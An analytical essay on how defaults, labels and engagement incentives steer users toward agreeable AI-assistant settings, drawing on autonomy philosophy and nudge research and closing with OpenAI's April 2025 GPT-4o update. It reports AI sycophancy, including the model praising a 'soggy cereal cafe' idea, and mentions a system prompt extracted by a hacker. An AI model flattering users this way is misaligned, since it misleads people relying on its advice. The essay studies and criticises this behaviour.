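# How engagement incentives steer users' choice of autonomy settings in AI assistants

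## Autonomy settings and why the user's choice is meant to justify them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions, draft text and give advice in conversation. When a user asks for help with a personal decision, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner, the assistant can comply, question the user's reasoning, or hold back help that the user may come to regret. An autonomy setting lets the user choose how far the assistant defers to them, questions them or protects them. Autonomy here means, roughly, a person's capacity to run their life by their own reasons. Configurability is the policy of letting each user choose such settings instead of fixing one for everybody.

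The company that offers this choice also designs the screen on which people make it, and it may earn more when they pick an agreeable assistant. It therefore has the means, and perhaps a motive, to steer them, which here means presenting the choice so that they pick one option more often. Steering is not necessarily wrong, since any screen has to put some option first and give every option a name.

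Suppose someone opens an assistant for the first time. An onboarding screen shows the question "How should your assistant respond to you?" and two buttons, "Supportive (recommended)" and "Critical". Supportive is a low-challenge setting, in which the assistant mostly agrees, reassures and complies, and seldom questions her. Under Critical, it looks for weak points in her plans and raises them before it helps. She taps Supportive. Three weeks later, she shows the assistant a plan to put her savings into a café, and it calls the plan inspiring and offers to design the menu.

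If the plan is bad, this is sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the company had given everyone such an assistant, she would have a fair complaint. But the company can reply that she asked for it. It is then treating her tap as a valid choice with the normal moral effect, much as a patient's consent permits an operation that would otherwise be an assault. Whether one tap on one screen can justify the assistant's behavior depends on why a user's choice is supposed to justify it at all.

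### The nearest controls in real products

As of late 2026, no major assistant has a setting called "autonomy." The settings companies offer mostly control tone, though a few affect more than that.

ChatGPT has the largest set. On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Less or Default (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*). About a month earlier, it had added Professional, Candid and Quirky to a menu of base styles (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). Komando (2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*) found all of these still in place in October 2026. By then the menu held Default, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Friendly, Efficient and Cynical.

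Turning down ChatGPT's warmth setting is supposed to change its tone without affecting the length or completeness of its answers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the setting with a request for job interview tips. The warmer sample opens with "You've got this", and the cooler one gives much the same advice in neutral prose. The café user who chose less warmth could therefore expect a similar verdict on her plan in a flatter tone. In practice, tone and substance may not be so separate. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Oxford Internet Institute paper which found that optimizing language models for warmth made them less reliable. However, that finding concerns how developers train a model, not a setting that users adjust.

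The base styles come closer to an autonomy setting. OpenAI describes Candid as offering "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and Friendly as giving guidance "aimed at helping users make their own decisions", which is the closest its wording comes to autonomy. Its sample answers differ in more than tone. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Default sample begins by consoling them that the worry is totally normal, while the Efficient sample corrects them with "You are assuming intent from silence." Still, OpenAI maintains that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates, and even Candid includes encouragement.

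Custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes in free text) and saved memories can override the style chosen from the menu. Komando warns that a person who once asked for encouragement may pick Candid and get something softer. Custom instructions also let a determined user write her own version of Critical. Custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build, have been another way to do this, but OpenAI plans to retire them in favour of plugins, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

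The closest match to the Critical button was Real Talk, an optional conversation style for Microsoft's Copilot assistant that "challenges assumptions with care". Microsoft presented it in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by March 2026. In a statement to the news site Windows Latest, published in *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026), the company called it an experiment whose lessons would go into Copilot more broadly. Other Copilot modes serve different purposes. Microsoft describes Think Deeper, for instance, by the detail and depth of its answers. Microsoft had earlier told Windows Latest that Real Talk was also meant to improve engagement, that is, how often and how long people use a product, so an assistant that argues back is not necessarily bad for business.

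Learning modes change what the assistant does as well as how it sounds. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, a notice from around mid-2026 about its assistant Claude, announces the end of the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles but keeps Learning. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has a style of the same name, which Anthropic still listed in 2026. *Output styles*, also from Anthropic, explains that this style asks users to write small pieces of the code themselves. Because it leaves some of the work to the user, Learning is in effect an autonomy setting, though it isn't labelled as one. Google's plans for Gemini looked more cosmetic. Pal (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*, reported tests of controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of its voice.

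Parental controls are also autonomy settings because they determine how far the assistant protects the user, but a parent chooses them for the user. The controls OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2025 let parents limit what ChatGPT tells their teenagers about body image, sexuality, dieting or risky activities, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The justification for these limits has to come from parental authority rather than the teenager's own choice.

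### Three families of theories

A control over how an assistant treats one's autonomy presupposes some idea of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) starts from the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own, and they often test their answers on a character invented by Thomas Hill, the Deferential Wife, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length. She wears what her husband likes and invites the guests he wants. She moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison, and feels no ambivalence about any of it. Imagine that she asks an assistant to draft her resignation letter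 so that she can follow him. (These philosophers were writing about people and not about chatbots, so the assistants below are extrapolations.)

On procedural theories, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how it was formed. For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is the agent's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, and the wife seems to meet this test. John Christman adds that she must not be someone who would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Marilyn Friedman holds that even a preference for subservience can be autonomous when it reflects what the person, on reflection, really cares about, although she ranks such a person as less autonomous than one who rejects the norms behind it. On all these views, a preference with any content can be autonomous if it has come through the right process. Critics reply that a hypnotist could implant both a desire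 and the wholehearted identification Frankfurt describes. Paul Benson adds that some norms are so deeply ingrained that people would not resist them even if they saw where they came from. A proceduralist would favour an assistant that helps the user reflect and then does as she asks. It might ask what she would be giving up and, once she had considered this, write a good letter without commenting on her marriage.

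On substantive theories, autonomy depends on what a person chooses, or on the values and attitudes behind her choice. Strong versions rule out some choices altogether, so nobody can autonomously prefer subservience, however carefully she has thought about it. Hill himself thinks the wife fails to respect herself. Susan Babbitt argues that full information and perfect reasoning would not help the wife, because deference has become part of how she sees herself. Weak versions rule out no particular choice but require certain attitudes, such as a sense of one's own worth. Benson's example is an excitable woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as an illness. She can still reason as well as before, but she stops trusting herself to act on her reasoning. A strong substantivist would want an assistant that keeps questioning the user's resignation and never accepts "always defer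 to me, and help me defer to him" as the last word. A weak substantivist would want one that builds the user's confidence in her own judgment, which relentless criticism could undermine. The standing objection to substantive theories is that they make "autonomous" a label for lives the theorist approves of.

Relational theories look at the person's social position and at whom she depends on. The term "relational" is also used more widely, to cover the view, which many proceduralists accept, that upbringing and relationships can strengthen or weaken the capacity for reflection. The distinctive claim is that social conditions are part of what autonomy consists in. Marina Oshana requires actual power and authority over the important matters in one's life, so a feudal serf lacks autonomy however contented he may be. She would ask whether the wife has money in her own name and could leave. Lee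 (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes the general aim as distinguishing social phenomena that support agency from those that hinder it. An assistant built on this view would watch for dependence, including any that it creates itself. It might write the letter, but it would also bring up work in the new city and the friends she is leaving, and it would try not to become her only adviser. A relational theorist could object to a Supportive setting that the user loves if it leaves her relying on the product every evening.

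### Why leave it to the user

Theorists disagree so widely that letting users decide has an obvious appeal. Defenders of this approach can give three reasons for it, and each assumes that the choice is really the user's.

One reason to honour the user's choice is respect for her judgment. Paternalism overrides a person's will for her own good, and it offends because it treats her as unable to decide what that good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that overriding her will loses something even when she is partly under outside pressure, so long as she keeps the basic ability to weigh her options. A company that shipped only a Critical assistant because it thought people needed one would be mildly paternalistic, since they could go elsewhere. But this kind of respect requires that the user has actually made a judgment. If the new user tapped Supportive only because of the word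 "recommended", the company that honours her choice is deferring largely to its own designers.

Another reason to let users choose is fairness. A company that fixed one manner for all its users would be taking sides between Friedman and Oshana on their behalf. Liberal political philosophers face a similar problem with rival ideas of the good life, and they usually respond by settling the rules of justice without relying on any one of those ideas. Configurability applies the same approach to a product, but imperfectly. Liberal neutrality was designed for states, which can coerce people. Letting a person's choice decide is also closer to the procedural view than to Oshana's, since she thinks people can choose their way into a condition without autonomy. Configurability is therefore better seen as a compromise than as neutral, and the compromise is fair only if users are really free to choose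 any of the options. A company that steers nearly everyone to Supportive has taken a side while making it look as though the users chose it.

Then there is knowledge. Users know their own aims, and these differ. In March 2026 Round Cat Rawlins, in *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, asked Microsoft to bring the mode back because it "exposed logical flaws" and acted as a thinking partner. Someone with stage fright ten minutes before a presentation wants nothing of the sort, and it may be the same person on another day. A company cannot easily guess this, so it asks. (On her first day, admittedly, a user may know what she wants from life without knowing which button serves it.)

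An answer is informative, however, only if people with different aims answer differently. In an invented example, half of all new users want support and half want challenge. On a plain screen, 80 per cent of each group pick the matching button, so a tap on Supportive raises the probability that the user wants support from 50 to 80 per cent. If that button is then labelled "(recommended)", and 95 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second tap it, a tap raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. The company therefore learns very little about what the 90 per cent of users who chose Supportive want.

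## How defaults and wording change which setting people end up with

The numbers in that example are invented, but behavioral scientists have spent more than twenty years measuring how much small features of a form or screen change real choices, mostly in areas such as organ donation, pensions, food and shopping. None of the experiments described below tested a setting in an AI assistant. The closest evidence from an AI product comes from ChatGPT's automatic router, and it concerns which model people end up using, not how the model treats them. The experiments are therefore an analogy, though a fairly close one where people could undo their choice with a click, as the café user can undo her tap on Supportive.

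The best-known study of defaults is about organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and others that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had no default and had to pick. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), a later paper on the same effect, reports that 42 per cent became donors when they had to sign up, 82 per cent when they had to decline, and 79 per cent when they had to pick. Changing the answer took one click, so physical effort can explain little of the 40-point gap between the first two groups.

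Johnson and Goldstein found a wider gap between European countries. Between 4 and 28 per cent of people had registered as donors where registration was required, while at least 86 per cent had not opted out where the law presumed consent. Actual donations differed far less, at an estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Donation also depends on families and hospitals, whereas an assistant's default setting takes effect with its next answer.

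### Why people keep the default

Suppose the café user's onboarding screen had come with Supportive already selected and a Continue button underneath. She might press Continue out of inertia, because changing the default takes a little effort. She would have to decide how much contradiction she wants before she has used the product at all. Inertia is also a natural explanation for patterns in pension enrolment. In a study that *The Limits of Defaults* cites, 86 per cent of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50 per cent when it was not.

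*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, examined how much of the default effect comes from the effort of switching. Two trained coders rated how much ease was likely to matter in each study, and their ratings did not predict the strength of the default. The researchers advise caution because few of the studies varied the effort of switching. Governments sometimes change how much effort is required. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement. Effort may therefore matter little on a screen that shows both buttons, but a good deal for a setting three menus deep.

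She might also read the default as advice, which is sensible because the company knows its product better than she does. The coders rated how much each default looked like a recommendation on a scale from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with a default effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever set them. But she would be wrong to treat the default as advice if the company preselected Supportive because supportive assistants keep people coming back.

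Finally, the default can act as a reference point. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and the default determines what counts as a loss. A user who switches from Supportive to Critical gives up warmth to gain candour, and the reverse is true for a user who starts on Critical. The meta-analysis found that effects were about 0.31 standard deviations larger where the default looked like the status quo, although this result weakened in a stricter analysis. The café user has little to lose on her first day, but after three weeks of encouragement she has something to miss, so the default's pull probably grows with use.

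Her keeping the default means something different under each explanation. If she kept it out of inertia, she has expressed no view about the settings. If she took it as advice, she has expressed some trust in the company. If she would now miss the warmth, she does prefer Supportive, but the default helped create that preference.

### Labels, order and timing

A label such as "(recommended)" makes explicit the advice that a default implies, and it can do this even when no option is preselected. The names of the options also matter. If the company called the same two settings "Agreeable" and "Honest", presumably fewer people would choose the first.

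There is less evidence on wording than on defaults, and it suggests that wording has smaller effects. Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, describes a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food choices in which changes to defaults and availability consistently outperformed information campaigns and labels. The comparison is loose, because a food label usually gives a fact about the food, whereas a name like "Supportive" makes an option sound appealing.

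The form of the question can also change the answer. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) cites earlier research in which asking people to choose an option and asking them to reject one did not produce mirror-image answers. "Which style do you want?" and "Which style would you rather avoid?" might therefore yield different numbers of Supportive users. Giving a reason for a default may also make it more effective. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) reports that defaults that came with a reason promoted purchases of green products by reducing people's resistance to being pushed. An assistant's onboarding screen could easily include a reason such as "most people find this more pleasant".

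The order of options also affects which one people choose. It probably matters little with two buttons side by side. It could matter more in a menu like ChatGPT's, which has seven styles, if people stop reading at the first one that seems good enough.

*The Limits of Defaults* reports that defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. The evidence comes from four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. Onboarding resembles the hurried condition because new users have to get through the settings screen before they can ask their question.

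She also has no experience of either setting. Johnson and Goldstein suggest that people often have no settled preference about organ donation until someone asks them, and they report that when Virginia began asking its residents, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided. Someone who has never had an assistant criticize her plans has even less basis for a preference, so the company's apparent advice influences her more. Asking her again after two weeks would help with the haste and the inexperience, but by then she would be used to whichever setting she started with.

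### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. Choosing an assistant's settings seems more like a consumer choice, although it doesn't involve a purchase.

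Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 450 effects of all kinds of nudge from over 200 studies. They found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults alone. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than unsuccessful ones.

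Researchers came to disagree about how much this bias distorts the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate which results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence for an average effect was inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for this group was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect.

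This is weaker evidence against defaults than it seems. The structure group mixes defaults with very different interventions, such as changing the range of options on offer. Another team estimated the corrected average for all nudges at about zero, but made an exception for defaults when it warned against expecting large and consistent effects. Some nudges may also work even if the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, and that the corrected averages are near zero because the models assume a symmetrical spread and so infer many unpublished negative effects. If most nudges did little and a few did a lot, the published results would look much the same. The statistics blog Data Colada rejects averaging such different interventions at all.

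A newer synthesis has not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of fourteen earlier meta-analyses that found an average effect size of 0.27, which dropped to almost exactly zero after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. Structure nudges again had the largest effect, at 0.40, but were not reliably better than the rest. Conti and colleagues also note that trials by two government nudge units changed behavior by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials in academic journals. The government trials did not include changes to defaults, so they are a reason to doubt large claims for reminders or rewording, but not for defaults.

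For an autonomy setting, 27 points is a reasonable but very uncertain first guess at the effect of a default. Naming a figure for the effect of a label such as "(recommended)" would be rash. A company can measure both effects by showing different screens to randomly chosen users and counting how many end up with each setting.

### Defaults that people know about

Defaults can influence people who know about them, so a company may not remove that influence by telling users, "We have preselected Supportive for you." *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar idea with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people set out what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Participants learned about the default either before or after completing the form, and had the chance to revise their answers. The default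 still affected their choices.

Later work mostly agrees. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants, and about 88 per cent of the effects it analysed concerned defaults. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That difference disappeared when the researchers kept only studies with a no-nudge group, and under some corrections for publication bias, so the safer reading is that disclosure makes little difference. In the only two field trials with real consequences, the difference was close to zero. *Defaults at Work* (2025) cites several experiments in which disclosure did not change people's sense of autonomy either.

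There is some contrary evidence. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* (2024) describes the research on disclosure as mixed and reports the effect in its title across the G7 countries. Getting people to think about a default may have a larger effect than notifying them of it.

It isn't surprising that a notice changes so little, since it makes switching no easier and doesn't help people without a preference form one. It may even sound like a recommendation. Bruns and colleagues point out that the wording of a disclosure probably affects whether people take the default as advice, and that a disclosure can cover a nudge's existence, its purpose, how it works or who is behind it. "We have preselected Supportive for you" discloses only that there is a default, while "We have preselected Supportive because people who use it come back more often" also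 discloses a motive. Since distrust weakens defaults, the second notice might well lead more people to switch, but experiments with hypothetical forms and small stakes are a poor guide to how many.

Disclosure may help people later. Cindy Bryce, one of the researchers on the advance-directive study, argued in comments published by Carnegie Mellon University that early disclosure lets people confirm or clarify their preferences when they face a decision again. Choosing an autonomy setting is this kind of decision, provided people revisit it.

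### What the people who follow the default want

Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to an onboarding screen with either an agreeable or a challenging default. Of every 100 users, 80 end up with the agreeable setting when it is the default, but only 20 do when the challenging setting is the default. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should contain the same mix of people, and the company can work out what that mix is.

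The 20 users who switch from a challenging default to an agreeable setting would presumably have kept the agreeable setting if it had been the default. By the same reasoning, the 20 who switch away from an agreeable default want challenge under either default. The remaining 60 keep whichever setting is the default.

| Users | With an agreeable default | With a challenging default |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who want agreement | Agreeable | Agreeable |
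| 20 who want challenge | Challenging | Challenging |
| 60 who follow the default | Agreeable | Challenging |
| Total with the agreeable setting | 80 | 20 |

This assumes that nobody rejects a setting just because it is the default. If five users in every 100 did, they would be among the 20 who switch on each screen. Only 15 would then want agreement under either default, 15 would want challenge, and 65 would follow the default. So at least 60 users in 100 must follow the default to produce these results, which is an unusually large number. At the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, 27 in 100 would follow it, again assuming that nobody rejects a setting for being the default.

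Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. That breaks down here, because the same 60 people would seem to prefer agreement on one screen and challenge on the other. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck propose a way round the problem in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (2020). They begin with consistent choosers, the people who would choose the same option whichever way the choice was presented, and treat only their choices as evidence of preference. The company cannot tell who these people are, since each user sees only one screen, but it can calculate what share of them prefer agreement:

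*share preferring agreement = A / (A + C)*

Here A is the proportion who pick agreement against a challenging default, and C is the proportion who pick challenge against an agreeable default. In the example both are 20 per cent, so half of the consistent choosers prefer agreement. If instead 90 of 100 users ended up agreeable under the agreeable default and 30 of 100 under the challenging one, the share preferring agreement would be 30 / (30 + 10), or 75 per cent. Allowing for contrarians widens this figure to a range of 75 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck's general result likewise gives a single figure under stronger assumptions and bounds under weaker ones.

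The formula covers only 40 people in 100, so a company can't conclude from the original figures that half of all its users want agreement. Depending on the other 60, the number who would be better off with agreement could be anywhere from 20 to 80.

The 60 followers may well differ from the 40 consistent choosers. In a model that Goldin and Reck (2018) set out in their *Online Appendix*, a person makes an active choice only if the expected gain exceeds some threshold, which varies from person to person. Consistent choosers will then tend to be people who have a lot at stake or who find settings easy to change. For example, 70 users might be slightly better off with agreement and 30 much better off with challenge. If 20 of the 30 make sure they get challenge, but only 20 of the 70 make sure they get agreement, the company sees the results in the table, yet 50 of the 60 followers would be better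 off with agreement. If the two settings were swapped in this example, the company would see the same results, but 50 of the 60 would be better off with challenge. The person who wrote to Microsoft asking for Real Talk back is surely a consistent chooser, and probably a poor guide to what would suit someone who has never opened the settings.

Conclusions about the whole population require knowing how preferences vary with sensitivity to the default. Goldin and Reck develop tools for this and illustrate them with data on automatic pension enrolment. A company could try something similar by reminding some users in both groups that the setting exists. Suppose that, after the reminder, 60 in 100 have the agreeable setting under the agreeable default and 30 in 100 have it under the challenging one. Then 30 want agreement under either default, 40 want challenge, and 30 still follow the default.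 The reminder has turned 30 followers into choosers, of whom 10 want agreement and 20 want challenge. That would suggest that followers lean toward challenge more than the original consistent choosers did, as long as the reminder favours neither setting.

Onboarding creates a problem that a reminder on the same day can't fix. In the model, a person who chooses actively learns what each option is worth to her and takes the better one. A new user can't learn that from two one-word buttons, however hard she thinks. So some of the 40 consistent choosers may be picking the wrong setting for them every time, and some of the 60 may not yet have a preference for the company to discover.

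## Why a company may gain when users choose an agreeable assistant

In the example above, 60 of every 100 users take whichever setting the company preselects, and the company does not know which one would suit them. It has to preselect something or make everyone choose, and its choice may depend on its own interests. If people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them, an agreeable default improves the figures managers and investors use to judge the product. The public evidence on this concerns whole models rather than autonomy settings. Nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, whose staff have talked to reporters and which published two accounts of its worst failure of this kind.

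### How agreement could pay

A company may gain most directly through daily use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a syndicated New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper he remembered the decision as controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. That October, a company memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

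In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. It plays down time spent as a measure of success and says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also tracks whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", reasoning that they come back to useful things. An agreeable assistant could do well on that measure without making any conversation longer.

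Suppose 100 million people pass through the onboarding screen in the example, and that people on the agreeable setting use the assistant 12 days a month, compared with 11 on the challenging one. Making the agreeable setting the default moves the 60 million people who follow the default onto it. This adds 60 million active days a month, or 2 million more users on an average day. No individual would notice using the assistant one more day a month. The figures are invented, and the extra day matters most because the company gains nothing if agreement doesn't bring people back.

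Advertising puts a price on an active day. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. By the end of August the business was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the figure after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Each of them is active on at least one day a week, so even at the post-holiday rate advertising earns no more than about 5 cents per active day. At 5 cents, the 60 million extra days would bring in $3 million a month, or roughly 1 per cent of the advertising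 business. (People who see advertisements must be worth more than this average, which includes subscribers who see none.)

OpenAI announced its advertising test in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), where it promised that advertisers would not influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent". A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the pledge about time harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises. That pledge also doesn't cover active days. Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a parallel with Facebook and warned that commercial incentives could eventually erode the early safeguards.

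Subscriptions work differently because a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however often she uses it, so the company mainly needs her to be satisfied when the next payment is due. OpenAI argues that this aligns its interests with hers, since people who get real help will keep paying. This holds when people can tell good help from bad, as when someone asks for a spreadsheet and finds out within minutes whether it works. But the café user has good reason to keep renewing until the flaws in her plan show, which may take a year, and even then she may blame the rent instead of the plan.

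Personalization may strengthen this effect, because an assistant that remembers its user is harder to replace. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a new default ChatGPT model and gave the enhanced personalization to Plus and Pro subscribers first. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

Every answer costs money to compute, so before OpenAI sold advertising, an extra active day from a free user was an expense that paid off only if the user later subscribed or if growth impressed investors. Cost also favours quick answers over careful ones. Finding the flaw in a business plan may take more computation than praising it, but criticism can also take little, as the six-word reply from ChatGPT's Efficient style showed. A company that wanted only to save money would therefore have reason to make its assistant brief,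 but no clear reason to make it flattering.

User ratings can make a model more agreeable even for people who never open a settings menu. Late in training, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Agreeable answers therefore become more likely if users rate them highly and those ratings feed into the score. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them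 could make it unsafe.

Companies may rely more on such signals as other ways of increasing use become less effective. In *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati describe employees' concern that people no longer responded to more intelligent models as they had when each big upgrade brought a surge in use. Public rankings add to the pressure. LM Arena, a well-known leaderboard, scores models by which of two answers people prefer. In a December 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company should top that leaderboard. The memo also called for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

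### Intended, tolerated and unplanned effects

A company might deliberately design its settings screen to put more people on an agreeable setting because they will return more often, but having that incentive does not prove that it acted on it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes reporting by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the last stage of training and that OpenAI wanted people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly. The Decoder connects this with ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several suggestions for what to ask next. If these reports are right, OpenAI intended to raise engagement, but they do not show that it meant to do so through flattery.

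A company might instead tolerate the effect. Its designers could preselect Supportive because it suits nervous newcomers, learn later that it also produces worse advice, and keep it because the engagement figures look good. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Foreseeing a harm and carrying on is different from intending it, though the user may see little difference.

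It is also possible that nobody plans the effect at all. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Imagine a team that tests a dozen onboarding screens with different colours, layouts and defaults, and keeps whichever one yields the most active days in the following month. With the figures used above, the screen with the agreeable default averages 11.8 days per user and the one with the challenging default 11.2. If active days have a standard deviation of ten, about 4,400 users per screen are enough to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The agreeable default wins, and nobody on the team needs to have thought about flattery or to know which feature of the screen made it win. (Whether such a process can manipulate anyone is a separate question.)

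These cases call for different remedies. A rule against designing screens to exploit users would restrain a company that intends the effect, but the team with the dozen screens would think it was already complying. That team needs to measure advice quality in its test, so that a screen can lose if it makes the assistant worse. A company that keeps the winning screen after somebody points out what it does is tolerating the effect.

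### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case began with a routine update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these versions, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return every day.

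HH combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

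Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and found that it felt off because it went too far in prolonging the conversation and validating the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

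OpenAI's managers had good test scores and contented users to weigh against the unease of some experts, and they decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

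User ratings may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was the original system prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's own two accounts differ in emphasis. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and later blamed the combination of changes. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that training on thumbs-up data at all was risky.

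Because HH differed from its predecessor in many ways, the A/B test cannot show that flattery brought people back. Better memory or fresher information might have done so. The test does show that a model can do better on the usual measures of success even when the company's own specialists find it fawning. The engineers who combined the changes do not seem to have planned the sycophancy, but if the tone team's warning reached the people who approved the launch, those people tolerated the sycophancy.

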